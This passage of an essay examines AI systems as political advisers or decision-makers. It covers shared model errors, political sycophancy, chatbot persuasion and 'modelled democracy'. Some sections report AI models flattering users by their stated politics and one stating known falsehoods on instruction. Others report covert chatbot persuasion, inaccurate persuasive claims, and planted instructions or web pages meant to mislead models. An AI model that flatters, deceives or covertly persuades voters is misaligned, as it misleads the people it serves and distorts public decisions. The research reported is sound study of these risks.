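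The models did well in one respect, because they matched voters to parties by policy, much as Lau and Redlawsk's measure of correct voting does. Changing a voter's position on a single issue moved the recommendations by 50 to 98 percentage points, while changing gender or region moved them by at most 7. But the models overwhelmingly recommended the Japanese Communist Party to left-leaning voters, although several other parties had similar positions on the issues tested. The party holds about 0.9 percent of the seats in the lower house. Hall and Miyazaki later repeated the basic experiment with newer models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, and Hall expects voters to get the same advice from all four.

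Hall attributes this to which text the models can access. The Communist Party publishes a newspaper, Shimbun Akahata, free online, and the party's website was among the sources the models cited most. Japan's major newspapers try to block the programs that gather text for AI companies, to protect their business. When Hall and Miyazaki asked the models to sort 30 web addresses into news and public relations, the models classified the big newspapers and broadcasters correctly but often labeled the party's site as independent journalism.

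The explanation is plausible but unproven. Simple policy matching could also have concentrated the recommendations on one party, although Hall argues that it would have spread them across the similar parties. If the Communist Party is even slightly closer than its rivals to a typical left-wing voter, an adviser who has to name one party will name it every time. A direct test would be to give the models full access to the newspapers and see whether their advice changes.

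If Hall is right, politicians could exploit the weakness. He expects parties to start writing web pages for models to read, as they once learned to write for search engines. A well-designed website might be enough to mislead a model that advises or overrules voters, whereas a campaign that wants to mislead the voters themselves has to reach a great many of them.

### Many models, few independent judges

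A government might try to correct such errors by letting many models vote. A thousand copies of one model would add little, because they would mostly repeat the same mistakes. Different models would help more, but less than one would expect from their number.

By the formula for shared errors, *n* judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ are worth

*n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this to nine models from seven companies, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o. The models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The right answer was whichever one most of 100 people had chosen.

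The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent judges. Even an unlimited number of similar models would be equivalent to only about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9 percent of the time, compared with about 0.02 percent for independent judges. Kohli estimates that ten people would be equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent judges on this and two similar tasks. That estimate is rough, and using people's own majority view as the standard may make them look better than they are, but it suggests that people's errors overlap less than models' errors.

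*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found the same problem in law, a subject closer to government. When models got a legal question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average. The table compares the best single model with a majority vote in that study and in Kohli's.

| Task | Models | Best model correct (%) | Majority vote correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
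| Colombian law | 15 | 90.5 | 84.3 |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 9 | 71.8 | 72.0 |
| The same task with different sentences | 9 | 84.2 | 77.7 |
| Which explanation is more plausible | 9 | 91.2 | 88.7 |
| Which of two answers is better | 9 | 95.5 | 92.7 |

The comparison is slightly unfair to voting, because the researchers could identify the best model only after they knew the right answers. A government that didn't know which model was best might still be safer with a vote than with a model picked at random.

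Better models may not solve the problem of shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with a third expected by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when different companies had built them.

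Correlations between pairs of models can also understate how often all of them fail together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All 67 missed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2 percent, while the pairwise correlations implied about 2.3 percent. The exact figure is uncertain because there were only 17 cases, and an error in the answer key would look the same as a failure by every model.

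Some proposals have one model check another instead of voting. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models accept the same false claim. If each accepts a share *p* of false claims, both accept

*p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*)

of them. With *p* at 30 percent and independent errors, that is 9 percent. With a correlation of 0.25, which is what Gorbett and colleagues measured in the written answers of 15 open models, it is about 14 percent. They also tried a method that reads a model's internal activity instead of its written answers. With one version of it, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. A more accurate checker would probably help more than one from a different company.

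### Answers that depend on who asks

Unlike the voters in Caplan's theory, a model has no reason to hold a belief for comfort, but its training can reward it for something other than being right. People tend to give high ratings to answers that agree with them, so training on those ratings can produce flattery, which researchers call sycophancy. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it made the model excessively flattering. The company said it had focused too much on users' short-term feedback.

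Törnberg and Schimmel tested for political flattery by changing only who seemed to be asking. They selected the 500 Pew questions that divided the parties most and added a sentence such as "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question." Without an added sentence, the six models were closer to Democrats on 70 to 77 percent of the questions. That share fell to between 14 and 43 percent when the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican and rose to between 85 and 93 percent when the asker claimed to be a progressive Democrat. Claiming to be a university researcher made almost no difference.

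This also complicates the evidence of slant. When Törnberg and Schimmel asked the models what answer an unidentified asker wanted to hear, the models picked the Democratic answer 75 percent of the time. They usually described this asker as a researcher or pollster. Törnberg and Schimmel conclude that part of the apparent left-wing slant comes from models accommodating an imagined academic. They acknowledge that a model's stated reasons may not match how it produces its answers. The wording of their prompts is also ambiguous, because a model could take "As a conservative Republican" as an instruction to answer like one, and following that instruction would not be flattery.

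Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, avoided this ambiguity by describing the user separately from the request. They gave 13 models, including DeepSeek-V3.1 and Gemma 4, short news stories with evidence for both sides and asked each model to comment under four conditions: with no information about the user, with a description of the user's political type, with the user's opinion of the story, and with both. The models most swayed by the user's opinion were not necessarily those most swayed by the user's identity. Giving a model a political persona of its own changed its starting position but had little effect on how far users could move it. Developers therefore can't stop a model from flattering users just by giving it firm political views.

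OpenAI found that strongly worded liberal questions pulled answers furthest from neutrality, which seems to conflict with Törnberg and Schimmel's results. Both findings can be true if models start somewhat left of center, because echoing a liberal would then move a model further from neutrality, while echoing a conservative would first move it back towards the middle.

If the rulings of a model with a veto over tariffs depended on whether a request seemed to come from the trade ministry or the steelworkers' union, whoever wrote the request would gain power. A government could check for this by submitting the same law under several names and requiring the same answer each time. This check resembles the one for partisan judges, in which an examiner swaps the headings of a table.

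The developer has more influence than any user. Anthropic trains Claude to discuss politics without taking sides, and says that changes to the system prompt can substantially change its answers. Neutrality is a reasonable aim, but a company could also use training and system prompts to favor a party or protect its own business. Mythos 5.1 was more willing than recent Claude models to follow system prompts that told it to state things it knew to be false, when it judged the falsehood fairly harmless. As Hall writes in Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture*, technology executives are for now left to decide the ideological direction of their models.

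### One judge for every decision

Ignorance of basic political facts is the voter fault best documented in surveys, and current models do not have it. But like voters, they rely on party labels when evidence is thin, their errors can lean in one direction, and their answers can reflect something other than the evidence. A single fault can also spread further through AI systems than among voters.

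Suppose 100 towns each decide whether to build a flood barrier, and each has a 10 percent chance of deciding wrongly. If their errors are independent, about ten towns get it wrong, and they can learn from the other ninety. If a single AI model with the same error rate makes one decision for all of them, there is a 10 percent chance that all 100 get it wrong, and otherwise none do. The expected number of mistakes is ten in both cases, but when the model is wrong, no town can discover the mistake by comparing its results with those of a town that chose differently.

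Kim and colleagues simulated a similar problem in hiring. Twenty firms each used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants for the same kind of job, and each interviewed the top quarter. About 20 percent of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms had ranked people at random, the figure would have been 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3 percent. Some of the rejected applicants were no doubt unsuitable, and careful human recruiters would have rejected them too. But an applicant whom the models misjudged had little chance of an interview at another firm, even though the firms used different models.

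An error in one AI model could affect decisions on tariffs, housing and pensions in the same week, in every country that had adopted it. A national electorate can also make a mistake that affects everyone in the country, but it decides only a few questions every few years, and the people who lost can campaign to reverse the result.

An owner's influence would spread in the same way. One employee might be able to change a model's rulings with a few lines of text, while changing an election result means persuading thousands or millions of people, most of whom will also hear the other side. In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorized change to the system prompt. Users noticed within hours because the replies were out of place. A change that made a model slightly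 more lenient towards one industry would be much harder to spot.

Central control does have an advantage: a developer who finds an error in a model can correct it everywhere at once, which nobody can do with an electorate. Examiners can also test a model on thousands of cases before it makes real decisions, and repeat the tests after every update. These safeguards work only if outsiders can run the tests and the owner cannot quietly replace the model afterwards. They also require someone who knows the right answer, and that person is easier to find for a question about Colombian law than for one about whether a steel town is worth saving.

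## Informing voters, simulating them or overruling them

An AI system with more knowledge than voters could share that knowledge and let them decide. It could also estimate what they would choose if they knew more, or predict their choices so that they don't have to vote on every question. Overruling them is the most drastic option and needs the strongest evidence.

### What people learn from chatbots

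Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested whether chatbots leave people better informed (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025, *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*). They asked 1,147 people in Britain to research two of four political topics, using either a chatbot or a search engine. Before and after doing the research, participants rated their agreement with true and false statements about all four topics on a seven-point scale. The two topics each person had not researched served as a comparison.

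Looking up information widened the gap between people's agreement with true statements and with false ones by about a quarter of a point. Chatbots and search engines had almost exactly the same effect, although chatbot users finished 6 to 10 percent sooner. Taylor and Richey also found in *AI chatbots and political learning*, which used two American experiments on crime rates and vaccine safety, that ChatGPT users learned more than people without help, but not substantially more than Google users.

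These results are reassuring about chatbots, but they give little reason to expect a better-informed electorate. Americans have had search engines for 25 years, and in 2026 a third of them still could not name the three branches of government. A chatbot reduces the effort of learning, which is *c* in Downs's condition, but even a small effort can outweigh a benefit worth a fraction of a cent. When people do use chatbots for politics and government, they mostly seek practical help. According to *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 89.5 percent of users' messages on political subjects involved looking up information, writing or handling documents.

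Chatbots can also get simple facts wrong. Just before the American midterm elections, McQue (2026) reported for the broadcaster NPR, in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, that chatbots were giving people wrong information about voting and recommending candidates. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarizes a study of seven chatbots, in which 13.9 percent of answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate and 5.9 percent contained errors that could mislead a voter, for example about a deadline. Claude gave wrong or outdated information one time in three and ChatGPT one time in ten. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings.

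### How far chatbots can persuade

Chatbots can also be used to change people's minds. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had almost 77,000 British adults each talk to one of 19 models, which argued for a set position on one of 707 political issues. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible raised people's agreement with the position by about 8 points on a scale from 0 to 100, and models told to concentrate on facts and evidence raised it by almost 11. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than one point.

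The more persuasive models were often less accurate. Overall, 81 percent of the models' claims were rated accurate in fact-checking, but one version of GPT-4o dropped from 78 to 62 percent when the researchers told it to concentrate on facts. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points, with about 30 percent of its claims inaccurate. Making more claims made models more persuasive, and models that made more claims also tended to get more of them wrong. The falsehoods probably didn't add to the persuasive effect, since telling a model to invent information made it no more persuasive.

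*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports that chatbots could also change people's views of candidates in American, Canadian and Polish elections. The effects were larger than those video advertisements typically have. In all three countries, models arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims than models arguing for their opponents. A chatbot's owner could therefore mislead one party's supporters more than the other's without wishing to deceive anyone.

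Newer models can persuade people better than experts can. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested AI models against 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and earned more if they persuaded more people. They shifted people's views by 8.3 points, 4.6 points less than the models did. The models lost this advantage when the researchers limited them to messages as short and slow as the debaters'.

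People were poor at noticing false claims. Their sense that a partner had lied or made things up was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were false. But the effects faded, and five to ten months later the models' effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9.

In most such experiments, researchers pay people to discuss politics with a chatbot. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied more ordinary use by building a chatbot and recruiting 3,160 American voters to use it. For eight weeks, one version quietly argued against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the conversation offered an opening. Other participants used a normal version and then had one openly persuasive conversation about the policy.

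The single conversation moved support for a basic income of $1,500 a month by 21 percentage points in the intended direction. Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved it by about 1 point, which could easily be chance. Four in ten users of the covert version never saw basic income mentioned, because they seldom raised anything related to it. On average, users of the covert version rated the chatbot as slightly more biased than users of the normal version did, and were slightly less willing to keep using it. A company that wanted to change many minds would probably have to argue more openly, which would make it easier to catch.

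On average, the open conversation made supporters of a basic income less favorable to it and opponents more favorable. Both groups may have heard good arguments that were new to them, but a method that can push people toward either conclusion does not help them find the right one. The size of the change in opinion is therefore a poor measure of how well a chatbot informs people. A better test would be whether people who start with opposite views end up with the same correct beliefs about prices, jobs or crime.

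### Citizens deliberating with one another

People can also learn from each other. In September 2019, the political scientists James Fishkin and Larry Diamond and their colleagues brought 523 registered voters to Texas for a long weekend called America in One Room. A polling organization had chosen the voters to resemble the American electorate. The voters read balanced briefings on immigration, health care, the economy, the environment and foreign policy, discussed them in small groups with a moderator, and questioned experts from both sides. Both the participants and a control group that stayed at home gave their opinions before and after the weekend.

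Many of the most partisan proposals lost support within the party that had favored them. The share of Republicans who wanted unauthorized immigrants to return home before applying to live in the United States fell from about 80 to 40 percent. Among Democrats, support for giving every newborn a government savings bond fell from about 60 to 20 percent. Democrats and Republicans also came to dislike each other less. In 2024, Fishkin and colleagues reported that the participants' voting intentions still differed from the control group's a year after the event.

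This counts against the view that most people are too partisan to reconsider. It is weaker evidence that participants reached better decisions, because moving toward the center is an improvement only if the center is right. People who agree to spend four days discussing policy may be unusually open-minded, and whoever writes the briefings has some influence over the result. Ahlstrom-Vij adds that a few days may not be long enough to develop a well-informed person's habits of thought.

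The event's main advantage over a chatbot is that participants hear from others whom a policy would affect. A farmer can tell the group what would happen to his harvest without immigrant workers, and someone can immediately question his account. The event's main weakness is scale, since it left only 523 people better informed out of more than 150 million registered voters. Most of the others would have to trust the participants' conclusions, much as Lupia's voters trusted an endorsement.

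### Counting the votes of imaginary informed citizens

Ahlstrom-Vij's "modelled democracy" would include everyone without requiring them to learn anything. Instead of casting a ballot, each citizen would be interviewed about their political preferences, background and political knowledge. A statistical model would then estimate what citizens would prefer if they were informed, and that estimate would decide the election.

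Ahlstrom-Vij denies that this is epistocracy, on the grounds that everyone could still take part and the model would not simply count the votes of the best informed. Brennan, however, classes a similar idea as epistocracy. Ahlstrom-Vij also argues that people really prefer what they would choose if they knew more. Suppose a woman supports cutting immigration only because she wrongly thinks this will help the economy. If she learned of her mistake, she would regret not having supported what she had really wanted. On this view, a government that followed her informed preference would be obeying her.

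The example is persuasive because the woman learns something and changes her own mind. Modelled democracy would change her contribution without teaching her anything. It would do so even if she had no false beliefs about immigration, because people who resemble her but score higher on a quiz tend to vote differently. Her regret is therefore a better argument for telling her the facts than for modelling her vote.

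The method also gives well-informed people more power than it seems to. Suppose a third of voters score zero on the quiz, a third get half marks and a third get full marks. An analyst fits a straight line to the support for a policy in each group and reads off its value at full marks. That value is

(5/6)*H* + (1/3)*M* − (1/6)*L*,

where *H*, *M* and *L* are the levels of support among high, middle and low scorers. If support among the low scorers rises by 6 points, the estimate of informed support falls by 1 point, because the line now suggests that knowledge turns people against the policy. Ahlstrom-Vij's regression is more complicated, but it can have the same effect. A low scorer's vote for a policy may then count slightly against it. A system in which some people's votes can count in reverse because they know little is hard to distinguish from epistocracy. It also invites cheating, since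 a supporter of the policy could fail the quiz on purpose and claim to oppose it.

The result also depends on which traits the analyst holds constant. The table shows three versions of Ahlstrom-Vij's estimate for the UK's 2016 referendum on EU membership. The last column adds each version's effect to the actual remain vote of 48.1 percent.

| Traits held constant | Effect of knowledge on support for Remain (points) | Actual result plus effect (%) |
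|---|---|---|
| Demographic traits, party and union membership | +5.1 | 53.2 |
| Demographic traits only | +6.3 | 54.4 |
| Demographic traits, party, union membership and authoritarian attitudes | +2.5 | 50.6 |

All three versions would have reversed the result, but Remain's lead would have ranged from about 1 to 9 points. Ahlstrom-Vij suggests averaging several reasonable models. Someone would have to decide which models are reasonable, and in a closer vote that decision could determine the winner. Ahlstrom-Vij reports that other researchers applied similar methods to elections with several parties and found that informed voters would probably have changed the outcome of one in six Canadian elections and two in six Swedish ones.

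He replies to worries about hidden bias that no electoral system is certain to reveal what the public wants, so demanding certainty would rule them all out. He is right about certainty, but critics of modelled democracy can point to a known problem, which is that adding one measure of attitudes halves the estimated effect of knowledge. People who distrust an ordinary election result can ask for a recount, but they cannot check an estimate of informed preferences this way because nobody has cast the votes it describes.

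Ahlstrom-Vij expects people to accept the results because the interviews would make them feel heard. *AI and Collective Decisions* (2026) offers some support for this. Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues built an AI interviewer that asked people about their lives and their views on workplace policies. All 181 participants in their experiment saw decisions that went against their stated preferences. Those who could explore other participants' experiences, partly through recordings of their voices, considered the decisions more legitimate. But nothing was at stake, and participants were told they had lost a majority vote. People might react differently if they lost because a model had revised their own answers.

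### Predicting each citizen's choices

AI models can also stand in for individual voters. In *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, Gudiño-Rosero (2026) describes work with Umberto Grandi and César Hidalgo on software agents that could cast a citizen's votes on separate policies. At present, someone who likes one candidate's tax policy and another's environmental policy has to choose between their whole platforms.

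The researchers used data from 267 volunteers who, during Brazil's 2022 presidential election, had repeatedly chosen between pairs of policies from the leading candidates' programs. They trained six language models on the choices of half the volunteers. The models then predicted the other half's choices from facts such as age, education and political orientation. The best model, LLaMA-2, was right 76.7 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Most of the models' predictions were also more accurate than assuming that people on the left always choose Lula's policies and people on the right always choose Bolsonaro's.

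This is impressive for models that knew so little about each person, and newer models may do better. But an agent with that accuracy would misrepresent its owner on almost one choice in four. If its errors were independent, it would have a 7 percent chance of getting ten choices in a row right. All six models also predicted liberals' choices better than conservatives', and graduates' choices better than those of people without a degree. The people surveys find least informed about politics would therefore tend to get the least accurate agents.

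Models were more useful for estimating the views of the whole group. The choices of a random 5 percent of the volunteers explained about 30 percent of the variation in the policies' overall popularity. Adding a model's predictions for more of the volunteers raised that to about 75 percent. A government could use this method to estimate public opinion more accurately from a small poll, without letting software vote on anyone's behalf.

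Even perfectly accurate agents would not remedy voters' ignorance, because they would copy people's choices, including those based on mistakes. If a man supports a tariff because he wrongly thinks foreigners will pay for it, an accurate agent will vote for the tariff. A developer could tell the agent to correct his beliefs before voting, but then nobody could check its accuracy against his actual choices. People could also try to manipulate the agents. Gudiño-Rosero has studied attacks in which someone plants instructions in the text that AI models read, to suppress some opinions or redirect a group's conclusions.

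### The best case for overruling voters

The case for letting AI override voters is strongest when most of them share an established error, the error seriously harms other people, and there is a clear standard of correctness. Suppose a town votes to keep using a well because the water looks and tastes clean, but tests show that the water contains enough lead to damage children's brains. The children can't vote, and a laboratory can determine whether the water is safe. Few people would defend the majority's right to keep the well open.

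But closing the well doesn't require giving an AI system general power over elections. In many countries, legislators have set a limit for lead in drinking water and given officials the power to enforce it. An AI system could help by reading the test results. Elected politicians would still choose the limit and could change it, so this would be delegation, like the Federal Reserve's control of interest rates.

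A popular tariff is a harder case, and more typical of politics. In 2018, the United States imposed tariffs on imported washing machines. Aaron Flaaen, Ali Hortaçsu and Felix Tintelnot found that washing machine prices rose by about 12 percent. Dryer prices also rose because people often buy the two together, although the tariffs did not cover dryers. The researchers estimated that the tariffs cost consumers about $1.5 billion a year and created about 1,800 jobs, or over $800,000 per job.

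Suppose 60 percent of voters support such a tariff, and two thirds of those supporters believe foreign manufacturers will bear the cost. An AI system could tell them that this is wrong. It might also predict the rise in dryer prices, the kind of indirect effect that Dal Bó and colleagues found voters overlook. And it could calculate that giving each of the 1,800 workers $100,000 a year would cost $180 million, less than an eighth of what the tariff costs consumers.

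The AI system could not work out from these facts alone whether the tariff is worth having. The tariff costs each household about $12 a year, and some people would gladly pay that to keep a factory open in a town with few other employers. The workers may prefer a job to a larger payment for doing nothing. Economists can add up the gains and losses in dollars, but doing so assumes that a dollar lost by a surgeon matters as much as a dollar gained by a factory worker. People who reject that assumption are not making a factual mistake.

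A widespread error also doesn't prove that the majority would change its mind. In this example, 40 percent of all voters support the tariff and are wrong about who pays. The tariff would keep its majority unless more than a quarter of them dropped their support on learning the truth. A government could find out by explaining the cost to a random sample of voters and asking for their opinion again. If the majority disappeared, the government would have a good reason to inform everyone else and hold another vote.

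Sapienza and Zingales found that telling people what economists thought hardly changed their answers. Even when explanations fail, there are milder tools than a permanent veto. A legislature could require an independent forecast before it votes on a tariff, or give the tariff an expiry date so that its members have to look at actual prices before renewing it. An AI system could write the forecast, and if it turned out to be wrong, voters could still ignore the next one.

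### Expertise, authority and moral achievement

Even if an AI system made better decisions than voters, including decisions about values, Estlund would still ask what gave it the right to rule. As Ahlstrom-Vij explains, Estlund holds that a political arrangement is legitimate only if nobody can reasonably object to it. People could reasonably object to extra votes for graduates, for instance, because graduates might share biases from wealth or race that outweigh the benefits of their education.

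Estlund's requirement is demanding, and the losers of any election might say they had reasonable objections too. But equal voting does not require them to accept that anyone else is a better judge than they are. Estlund also allows that people can sometimes have a duty to obey without having agreed to it. His example is a flight attendant who gives orders after a plane crash, when it would be wrong to refuse to help. The same reasoning could support obeying an AI system in an emergency. It works less well for tariffs, because there is time to argue and people reasonably disagree about who should decide.

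Donahue (2025) argues in *AI rule and a fundamental objection to epistocracy* that the most popular objections to epistocracy do not apply to rule by an AI system that makes more correct decisions than any person or group. This is plausible for some of the objections. Such a system would not rank citizens by their knowledge or belong to a privileged class. If it is more accurate than everyone else, any bias it has must also do less harm than people's mistakes.

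Real systems do not come with that guarantee. Current models often lean politically in one direction, and those in the Brazilian experiment represented graduates better than other people. Estlund's worry about biased graduates can therefore extend to the text a model learned from and the company that trained it. Donahue shows that these objections would fail against a perfect judge, which makes it more important to establish how far an actual system falls short of one.

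Donahue's own objection applies even to a perfect judge. He argues that no form of epistocracy gives a people, as opposed to its individual members, enough opportunity to build a record of moral achievement. In 2015, for example, 62 percent of Irish voters chose to legalize same-sex marriage. If an AI system had imposed the same law years earlier, couples would have had the same right to marry, but the Irish public would not have reached the decision through its own debate and could not take pride in it.

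But waiting harms particular people. A couple who could not marry in 2005 might reasonably say that their rights mattered more than their neighbors' chance to improve morally. Courts sometimes impose such changes for that reason, as the US Supreme Court did for same-sex marriage in 2015, the year of the Irish vote. A people might also achieve something by deciding together to build a just AI ruler, although later generations would have no comparable decision to make.

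The objection is therefore strongest against an AI system that decides everything. A veto limited to tariffs would leave citizens many other ways to achieve something together. Anyone who opposes such a veto has to rely on Estlund's question about authority and on the lack of evidence that an available system would use the veto well.
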